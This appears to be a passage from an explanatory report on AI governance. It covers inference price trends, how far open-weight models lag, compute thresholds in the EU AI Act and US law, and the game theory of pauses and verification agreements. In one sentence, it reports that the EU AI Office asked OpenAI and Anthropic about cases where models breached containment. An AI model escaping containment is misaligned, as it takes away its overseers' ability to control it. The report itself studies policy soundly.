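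To allow for this, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks. They collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used. They kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted this equation:

log(price) = constant + *β*₁ × log-odds of a correct answer + *β*₂ × time

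The coefficient *β*₂ gives the change in price at a fixed score. The price fell 5.3-fold a year for a set of hard science questions, with a 90% interval from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold, and about 12-fold a year for competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold, but it came from only 13 data points and its interval included no fall. Prices fell fastest for high scores. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

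Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can hold. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much. On the science questions, progress was about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. A user with a fixed budget therefore gets improvements more slowly than the record scores suggest, at least on that test.

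*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline, based on 21,024 posted prices. Zhu first followed each model's price from month to month, as official statistics often do for other products, and found that prices fell about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu then estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks and found that the price of a token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%.

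The whole difference came from new models, which offered more capability at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Half of the decline occurred in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, though a moderate decline is within its margin of error.

Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task had fallen. The only token counts available were from the summer of 2026, and he had to use them for every earlier month, which hides any change in how many tokens a model used. He withdrew a per-task result that had appeared in an earlier version of the paper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, that estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, across models and reasoning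 settings. His own per-task prices covered only 14 of the 87 models on that cheapest path, so they can't confirm or contradict the estimate.

The difference between tokens and tasks explains only part of the gap between a 40% fall and a 13-fold fall. Zhu's index also gives equal weight to every listing, including models that few customers would choose. A similar index of 56 models with usage data from 2025 fell sevenfold a year, and about 20-fold when heavily used models counted for more. The studies that follow the cheapest route are more relevant to someone who wants a known result as cheaply as possible. They suggest a fall of roughly 5-fold to 13-fold a year, though Zhu's index was flat for some months in 2026, so it is unclear how long this will continue.

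### What would survive an investment crash

If investors stopped paying for new frontier models, the data centres and chips would still exist, and companies could use their training chips to answer queries instead. Running existing models might become cheaper at first. Later, as chips wore out, the models' availability would depend on whether users paid enough to cover the cost of new chips.

For closed models, as with Heron, whether a capability stays available would also depend on the owner. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors would have a good reason to keep selling access, because the training cost is sunk and any income above the running cost is a gain. But they could also sell the model to a single customer or shut it down.

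Open-weight models don't depend on one owner, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of some older models had risen, generally because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them. Publishing the weights allows others to host a model but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. An old model also becomes less useful as the world changes, since its training text contains nothing about later laws or software versions.

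Today's prices may be a poor guide to prices after a crash, because Zhu warns that some sellers may set prices far from cost to win customers. Open-weight prices are probably more reliable, because hosts compete to run the same model and can't charge much more than the chips cost them. Prices would probably also fall much more slowly after a crash. Zhu found that existing models hardly became cheaper, so most of the decline depends on someone continuing to train new ones. These could be small models, though, which cost far less to train than the frontier models investors had stopped funding.

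Prices seem to have considerable room to rise. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not increased as the tasks have become longer. If half of the attempts fail and the user pays for them all, a success costs about 6% as much as a person's work. Prices could then rise tenfold and still leave a saving of about 40%, before counting the time people spend checking the results. Where checking is slow or mistakes are expensive, a much smaller rise could make the model not worth using.

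### How far behind open-weight models are

After a crash, the public could rely most on the best open-weight models. According to Fogelson and colleagues, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A 2024 estimate had put the lag at about a year. Both estimates predate the leading models of 2026, so the current lag could be longer or shorter.

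At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a three-month lag is about 3.5 points. On the time horizon, if task length doubles every 3.6 months, a model three months behind can complete tasks 56% as long as the leader's. The gap in hours therefore keeps growing, from 18 hours when the leader is at 40 and the follower at 22, to 70 hours when the leader is at 160 and the follower at 90.

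The lag also matters less to users on small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025, open-weight models had the best scores for their price on the hard science questions across most of the low and middle price range. Closed models mostly held the top scores, but they cost more.

### Why wider access doesn't remove the leader

Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 to $5. The improvements that produce such savings also help the largest spenders, so Pilz and colleagues expect capabilities to spread while the leaders stay ahead.

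Their model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that developers use only models they trained themselves. But the largest developers have increased their spending much faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens their lead. Sharing models narrows it, especially when a developer publishes the weights, because others then don't have to wait for training to become cheap.

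Even near a performance ceiling, a leader can keep its advantage in zero-sum settings such as high-speed trading or lawsuits, where a slightly better model can win most of the reward.

### When a lead fades

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) calculates how a lead changes over a long time. A "meek" model is one trained on a small, fixed budget, here $1,000. The leader starts with the same budget but increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold, so effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the meek model's developer and 14-fold for the leader.

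They use a version of Hoffmann's law in which the reducible loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.155). If *R* is the reducible loss at the start, the gap in loss after *t* years is

*R* × (3.9^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*))

Both terms shrink towards zero, but the leader's shrinks faster, so the gap widens for the first 3.3 years and then closes. After that point, the leader has so little loss left to remove that the follower gains more each year than the leader does.

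The table extends this example to two other measures. As in the earlier chain-of-steps example, the test score starts at 2%, and task length doubles whenever the reducible loss halves.

| Years | Gap in loss | Gap in test score | Follower's task length | Leader's task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 points | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 35 points | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 32 points | 8 | 60 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 6 points | 69 | 3,600 |

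Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers, who would look at different columns. One checks her agent's work every few hours, so she cares about the test score, and after 20 years she would hardly notice whether she had the leader's model or the follower's. For the other, who wants to hand over the longest task possible, the leader's model is about 50 times better by then, and the difference is still growing.

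Their paper turns this contrast into a theorem. Let *P*(*C*) be performance at effective compute *C*, and suppose that more compute never makes performance worse. The follower's compute grows by a factor *a* each year and the leader's by a larger factor *b*, both above 1. They call a measure "meek" if, for every such pair,

*P*(*b*^*t* × *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* × *C*₀) → 0 as *t* grows

and "mighty" otherwise. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, given a technical condition that rules out irregular growth.

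The double logarithm appears because compute grows exponentially. The logarithm of the leader's compute grows in proportion to *t* × log *b* and the follower's in proportion to *t* × log *a*, so the ratio between them settles at log *b*/log *a*, which is 1.93 in the example. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a fixed difference of 0.66. On a measure that grows exactly as fast as log log *C*, the gap therefore neither closes nor widens in the long run.

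Very few useful unbounded measures grow more slowly than log log *C*, which rises by only 0.69 when compute is squared. A capability index that rises with log *C* grows much faster, and task length faster still, so the leader keeps its advantage on both. The result also holds if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though a gap on a meek measure then takes longer to close.

### What the theorem leaves out

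The theorem describes the very long run. In the example, the leader spends about $340 million in year 10 and over $100 trillion in year 20, which is about the world's annual economic output. Its spending would have to stop growing well before then. If spending stopped growing after year 10, the leader's task length would stay about seven times the follower's.

Real followers also do better than a developer on a fixed budget would. Using slightly different growth rates, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that such a developer progresses at about 55% of the leader's speed. If it had been level with the leader when GPT-4 came out, it would have been more than a year behind by October 2025. Epoch AI measured a gap of three months for open-weight models, whose developers can also raise their budgets and learn from the leaders' models.

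The direct evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap on a broad knowledge test had narrowed considerably. When they compared models by size, the gap seemed constant or growing. They also doubt whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, because it describes systems that get ever closer to predicting human text, while reinforcement learning can teach skills that the text does not contain.

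Sometimes only a model's rank matters. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader can win every time, even as its lead shrinks towards zero. In chess, a better program adds nothing against human players, because any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, but the stronger program still has the advantage when two programs play each other.

The same distinction applies to dangerous capabilities. Helping a novice through the key steps of making a weapon mostly requires a fixed level of ability, and once a frontier model reaches it, developers with small budgets may eventually train models that do too. Supervising the few largest developers, or setting legal thresholds based on training compute, would then only delay the spread of the capability. But the number of targets an attacker can reach at once depends on how many copies of a model they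 can run, so whoever can run the most keeps an advantage even after everyone has the weights.

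## Legal thresholds based on training compute

A law aimed at the most capable AI models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they are released. Several governments use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply. Developers can estimate a training run's compute while planning it, and only a few can afford a very large run. But each year a given capability takes less compute to reach, and more developers can afford any given amount of compute.

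### The thresholds now in law

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is over the threshold.

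A lower threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The Stack reports that the Commission's guidelines set it at 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate text, images or video, and that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute.

The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) expects the compute figure to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with limited staff needs a clear cut-off to decide which models to examine. *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (LexisNexis, 2025) also describes the Commission as short of resources.

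The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that amendments that came into force in July delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

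American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in its AI safety law, SB 53. The law's strictest transparency duties apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses 10²⁶ FLOP too.

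Neither threshold is high by today's standards. A training run using GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips at a third of their top speed would pass the European threshold in a day and a half and the American one in two weeks.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. In 2025, MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving developers a way to contest their classification. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though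 tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months.

### The case for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as the best available way to decide which models to examine more closely. According to scaling laws, loss falls as training compute grows, and a model with lower loss is usually more capable. More capability brings more risk, partly because people can misuse abilities such as hacking, and partly because they rely more on a capable model and suffer more when it fails. These relationships are all imprecise, so the paper calls compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

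The advantages of a compute threshold are mostly practical. Training compute is inexpensive to calculate, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the law will usually end up with a weaker model, so such evasion partly serves the law's purpose. Because compute costs money, the burden also stays on developers who can afford to comply.

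Better indicators of risk than training compute are available too late. Testers can't measure a model's capabilities until it is finished, and nobody knows how many users it will have until after release. Heim and Koessler therefore want the compute threshold to trigger only early steps, such as notifying the government and testing for dangerous abilities. The test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would also allow a law to require some safeguards from the start, as long as developers can drop any that prove unnecessary.

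If a compute threshold covers a harmless model, the developer only has to file a notice and run some tests that it might well have run anyway. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because then the law doesn't require anyone to look for the danger. Most objections to compute thresholds are about this second kind of mistake.

### Capability that the count leaves out

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and the largest addition they knew of for a large model was about 14%. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so counting fine-tuning would mean repeating the calculation.

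This advice is outdated because of reinforcement learning, which by Ord's reading took about half of Grok 4's training compute. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and the same amount on reinforcement learning. The model is over the European threshold if both stages count and under it if only pre-training does. The preamble to the AI Act uses the broader count, which includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

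Even a complete count of training compute gives every operation equal weight, although reinforcement learning has often improved models far more per operation than pre-training has. Two models with the same total can therefore differ greatly in ability.

The compute used in distillation is harder to count. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind point out that regulators typically count the compute used to train the small "student" model but not its larger "teacher". Meta, for example, distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. If DistilBERT's 3% ratio held for large models, a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could be distilled into a student of almost equal ability with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. That ratio comes from one small, early model and may not hold for larger ones, but the leading companies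 now commonly use distillation.

Developers also use compute to prepare for training. Generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of its pre-training budget. The AI Act counts such compute, while the Biden order did not. Neither clearly covers reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning and can take a lot of compute to build. Kimi K2's developers also used models to create entire practice environments, including the tasks and the marking schemes.

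Some gains take no training compute. OpenAI's o3 performs much better with tools such as web search, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model better at programming largely by connecting it to other software.

Epoch AI and its co-writers think governments could deal with steady improvements in pre-training by updating the threshold from time to time. They doubt this is enough when the stages of training keep changing, because nobody knows how much each stage adds or how the stages interact. They still think compute is useful for deciding which models to examine, since the most capable models will probably keep coming from the largest spenders.

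### Inference at deployment and during training

The count also leaves out inference compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), Ord suggests a rule of thumb for comparing its effect with that of pre-training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10,000 times the usual inference compute is an increase of four orders of magnitude. With that increase, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP should perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10²⁷. Its training compute is a tenth of the European threshold, but it should perform like a model well above the American one. By the same rule, it would need only 27 times the usual inference compute to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold.

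Ord wrote that this threatened to break the whole approach. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), his later report for the AI governance research centre GovAI, uses the same example but concludes more cautiously that extra inference "complicates" thresholds. Models above the threshold can use more inference too, so those with the most training compute will probably still be the most capable. Gains from inference also tend to level off after a few orders of magnitude, although developers are raising that limit. OpenAI's o3, for example, could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as the small reasoning model o1-mini.

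The milder conclusion seems right for ordinary use, where few people will pay 10,000 times the normal price for an answer. It is less reassuring when someone needs only a few excellent answers, for instance about how to obtain a biological weapon. The cost of inference hardly matters to that person, so many more models become good enough for their purpose.

Counting inference compute toward the legal threshold would be awkward because the law would have to cover uses of a model instead of the model itself. The same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained to use long reasoning. He admits that this would make the rules more complicated and the dividing line less clear.

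Heavy inference at deployment would also change which risks governments face. If each task took 100 times as much compute, a company could run only 1% as many copies of a new model on the same chips, so the model's arrival would be less of a shock. Anyone who stole the weights would still have to pay to run them. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments time to study them. But companies can spread inference over many smaller data centres, so officials would learn less by watching the largest sites, and controls on chip exports would probably be less effective.

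In Ord's other case, a developer uses the extra inference during training, as DeepMind did with its Go-playing system, AlphaGo Zero. The system's network played against itself with the help of a search program that looked many moves ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to choose the moves found by the search without searching itself, and repeated the process with the improved network. Within 36 hours, the system was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The final network played at a professional level even without search.

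If this worked for language models, a developer could train a model on the results of long, compute-intensive reasoning so that it answers quickly and with little compute. Ord is unsure whether it would work, because the process might level off early or succeed only in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics.

A compute threshold would handle this case better in one respect, because inference during training counts as training compute. But according to Ord, the European threshold requires oversight only once the developer puts the model on the EU market. A company could improve a model through many rounds and use it internally without outsiders knowing. Huijts likewise notes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the AI Act.

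### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and lawmakers set their threshold at that amount. If the compute needed for this capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it is 10²⁵/*g*ᵗ FLOP. The table compares *g* = 3 with *g* = 16.

| Years since the law | Compute needed at 3× a year (FLOP) | Compute needed at 16× a year (FLOP) |
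|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |

After three years, the threshold is 27 times too high at the slower rate and about 4,100 times too high at the faster one. Training the original model in four weeks would have required about 40,000 of the A100 chips used for GPT-4, running at a third of their top speed. Three years later, training an equally capable model in the same time would require about 1,500 of those chips at the slower rate and ten at the faster one.

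The compute needed to reach the capability would fall below even the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP in a little over four years at the slower rate and 20 months at the faster one. After that, the Commission's guidelines might not treat the model as general-purpose.

The faster rate comes from studies of how quickly followers catch up. Catching up matters here because a threshold fails as soon as one small developer reproduces the capability using less compute than the threshold. But estimates of the rate range from about twofold a year to far more than 16-fold, and small developers would benefit less if many compute savings appear only in large models.

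A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimates the largest training run each year and assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below it much as it has been since 2010. The last column is calculated from the projected totals.

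| Start of year | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP so far | New models per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | – |
| 2027 | 30 | 20 |
| 2028 | 80 | 50 |
| 2030 | 235 | about 78 |

An office that could examine 20 new models a year would cover all the new models in 2026, two fifths of them in 2027, and about a quarter in each of 2028 and 2029.

These are median figures, and the total for 2030 ranges from 61 if investment levels off to 528 if it booms. Epoch AI counts only notable models and counts each large training run once, even if the developer later makes several versions from it, so a law that treated every version as a separate model would cover more. The early totals could, however, be too high, because the median case assumes that the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, and OpenAI's runs, at least, have probably grown more slowly.

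The threshold has to fall to keep covering the same capability, but it has to rise to keep the number of covered models manageable. Suppose it started at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and rose 4.6-fold a year, in line with the compute used in the largest training runs. It would reach 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2030. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take only 1.2 × 10²⁴ by 2030, about 1/36,000 of the threshold.

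### Raising the number

According to Heim and Koessler, governments might raise a threshold if the models it covers turn out to be fairly safe, or if cheaper compute brings small developers under rules meant for large ones. They might lower it as methods improve. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks and failures, neither of which depends much on compute.

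Raising the threshold once has only a limited effect. In Epoch AI's median projection, models above 10²⁷ FLOP appear about a year later than those above 10²⁶, but there are still more than 100 of them by 2030. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore cut the number of models above it in 2030 by roughly half.

Governments could instead index the threshold to the size of the largest training runs, so that it rises with them. This makes most sense if growth in capability lasts, because then the least familiar dangers will keep appearing in the newest and largest models. But the law would stop covering older capabilities while people could still use them. Indexing is therefore safe only if governments have found other ways to deal with those capabilities by the time the threshold passes them.

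### Covering only the largest models

A law could also set its threshold relative to the largest training run, for example by covering any model trained with more than a tenth of that run's compute. Epoch AI's median projection is 11 such models in 2030, and its low and high projections are 3 and 56. A fairly small office could examine them all, except in the high scenario.

The main difficulty is that developers would need to know how much training compute their rivals use, which the leading companies no longer publish. A competitor's change of plans might also bring a company under the law or take it out. A regulator could solve most of these problems by collecting the figures in confidence and announcing a new cut-off each year, though a developer that had already started a long training run would still face some uncertainty.

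Examining the largest models gives useful warning only if other developers take a while to catch up. If they are only a few months behind, as the best open-weight models were in late 2025, the warning is short. If progress stalls, models just below the compute threshold may be as capable as those above it, and there would be little reason to treat them differently.

### Testing for capability

Capability tests measure dangerous capabilities directly, so they can identify a model made dangerous by distillation or reinforcement learning as well as one made dangerous by size. They are best suited to capabilities that remain available over time, because they still apply after a dangerous capability has spread to small models.

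Regulators still need some kind of filter because, with over 200 models above 10²³ FLOP by 2025, they could not give each one months of expert attention. They could require a short set of automated tests for all of them and reserve the full examination for those that do well. For open-weight models, the tests would have to come before release.

Testers also have to decide how much inference to allow. A model that fails with a short answer may succeed with a very long one, so Ord argues that evaluations should allow a generous amount. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how to comply with the AI Act, already requires developers to account for inference compute.

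According to Ord, the EU could move towards capability-based rules using powers already in the Act, but California could not do this under SB 53. The Commission does not seem to be in a hurry to do so. LexisNexis reports that the Commission "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk for 2026.

### Regulating companies

The remaining option is to regulate the developer. Duties could apply to everything a company builds once its revenue, research spending or total compute passes a threshold. This would cover teacher models, experiments and systems used only inside the company, which a threshold for released models can miss. Final training runs account for a minority of research compute, so much relevant activity happens outside them. Ord sees the secrecy around internal models as a reason to take this approach.

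The EU already regulates companies to some extent. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a commitment under which developers must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who provides support and monitoring, and who checks that the arrangements work. Developers must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. These duties still depend on the threshold, because a company takes them on only if it has a model that counts as a systemic risk.

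The AI Office has also begun to ask about companies' internal conduct. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment and what they had changed as a result. A company-based law would let regulators ask such questions before any model reached the market.

Revenue is an easy trigger to verify, but it can lag years behind capability. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell would escape California's strictest duties, even if it had trained one of the best models in the world. A threshold based on research or compute spending would cover such a company earlier.

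Company-based rules work well if growth continues and the same few firms stay in the lead. They do less to address lasting availability, because a threshold high enough to exempt small firms would also exempt one that distilled a dangerous model from someone else's. To cover that gap, governments could place permanent duties on the biggest spenders and require everyone else to run brief, cheap capability tests on a general-purpose model before publishing its weights.

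## Pauses and international agreements while compute keeps growing

Compute thresholds determine which models regulators examine, but they don't slow development. In 2026, several leading developers began to argue for slowing it, and two of them briefly stopped or postponed training. Chip makers kept making chips in the meantime, so anyone planning a pause has to consider what developers would do with the extra compute afterwards.

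### What each limit leaves in reserve

People use the word "pause" for quite different measures. Governments could halt large training runs, cap the stock of AI chips, or slow research by restricting experiments and the use of AI to develop AI.

If developers halt their training runs but keep buying chips, they build up a compute overhang, which is computing capacity that nobody is using to advance capability. Progress could jump when somebody starts using it. If capacity doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold during a two-year pause. If research speeds up only with the square root of compute, it would then be four times as fast. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the recent rate for newly sold chips, compute would grow about 6-fold and research would be about 2.5 times as fast.

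Capping the stock of chips keeps this reserve from forming, but researchers can still find better methods on the chips they have. Restricting research stops methods from improving but lets the stock of chips keep growing. The table shows the effective compute available after two years without large training runs. It assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months unless capped, and that methods improve threefold a year unless research stops.

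| Limits besides the halt to training runs | Chips | Methods | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16× | 9× | 144× |
| Cap on chips | 1× | 9× | 9× |
| Stop to research | 16× | 1× | 16× |
| Both | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The figure of 144 is probably too high. Methods would improve more slowly without large runs, since the benefits of some methods appear only at scale. Customers would also be using most of the new chips, so developers would lose income by moving all those chips to training. Companies that expected a long pause might also buy fewer chips.

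### How much delay survives the restart

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, compute doubles every six months and research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year.

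If everyone pauses for two years at the start of this period, research resumes at four times its original capacity. The time *T* that the same progress then takes, in months, satisfies

4 × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

The left side is the research done in the *T* months after the restart, and the right side is the research the whole period requires. Solving for *T* gives 6.5 months. The table repeats the calculation for other pauses.

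| Length of pause (months) | Time from restart to final milestone | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 21.6 |

The two-year pause delays the final milestone by only about one year. After the pause, the new capabilities also arrive nearly three times as fast, which leaves less time to respond to each. If governments had frozen the stock of chips during the pause, the final milestone would be delayed by the full two years, and the new capabilities would again arrive over 18 months.

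### Safety research during the pause

The usual reply is that while chips accumulate during a pause, researchers can also learn how to control AI systems, and companies and governments can prepare for them. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal level of effort cuts the danger at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been, and two years cut it to about 13%. On these numbers, what people learn during the pause outweighs the faster progress afterwards.

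This assumes that safety knowledge grows at a steady rate while capability stands still, and that the danger of training a new model depends on how much more capable it is, not directly on how quickly it arrives. But researchers may learn little about controlling much stronger systems from the ones they already have. Someone who thinks that courts, schools or armies need a fixed amount of time to adjust to each new capability should also worry more about an overhang than Gan's model implies.

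The National cites a study in which generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025, and argues that a slowdown would give businesses time to use the AI they already have. Businesses would then lose less from a pause, though using existing AI more wouldn't make the next models any safer.

### A country that pauses alone

A leader that stops gives its rivals time to catch up, but they may need longer than the size of its lead suggests. Gan's follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn. If *a* is constant, the follower draws level after

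ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months

Under Gan's settings, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up. It would need only six months if it had kept pace through its own research alone.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a similar argument about the real rivals, American and Chinese developers. It estimates that the Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American companies held back each new model for six months longer, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. But this would delay releases without slowing the growth of capability inside the American companies.

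ChinaTalk also expects limits on American compute to erase only part of the lead, because each further step in capability requires multiplying the compute. If ten times the compute adds 8 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, as in the Llama 3.1 family, halving a training run's compute lowers the score by 2.4 points, or about two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The loss would grow over time if developers also had less compute for experiments.

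### The agreement clock

A pause by both sides could last longer, but either side could secretly break it. Gan's main example assigns the following values to each country's possible outcomes.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

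Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Inspectors can change this if they discover a secret programme early enough. The other country then restarts its own development, and the cheat ends up in a race worth 1.0. The time available for this is the response window. When the follower cheats, the window is its catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. A chance of discovery *p* within the window deters cheating if

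2.5 ≥ *p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2

which means that *p* must be at least 32%.

Inspections cost money, and a joint pause is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a race. Gan sets the cost so that neither country would pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, expected findings a month, which is one every 18 months. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of discovery. If the window is *w* months long, the condition for cooperation is therefore

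0.383/*w* ≤ 0.056

The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most monitoring that both countries would pay for. The figure 0.383 is −ln(1 − 0.32), calculated before 0.32 was rounded.

The window starts at 12 months and shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's AI improves, because a follower that cheats later has more compute to do it with. It falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the countries would no longer both pay for enough monitoring.

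Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds, because a country that cheats despite a 32% chance of discovery still succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 expected findings a month at the start of the pause, more than three times the rate the countries would pay for.

### Which assumptions move the date

Gan describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario. The 18 months, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the values that countries are assumed to place on survival or control are not based on evidence. In Gan's tests, compute growth and the cost of monitoring change the date most.

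| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified safety research in both countries, at the leader's level | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
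| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the joint pause more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for inspections. The 31.8-month figure is partly a result of the set-up, because after that month the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up.

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, which is far longer than any time in the table. But Plan A also has inspectors counting chips, and the catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows. If the two countries stopped adding chips as well as training models, it would stay at 12 months. A cap on chips therefore helps keep the agreement stable during the pause, as well as preventing a jump when training restarts.

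A more dangerous race can make a joint pause harder to sustain. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 40% in a race and 10% in a joint pause. Gan's simulation of the same scenario gives 80% for a race. If governments believed that, a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

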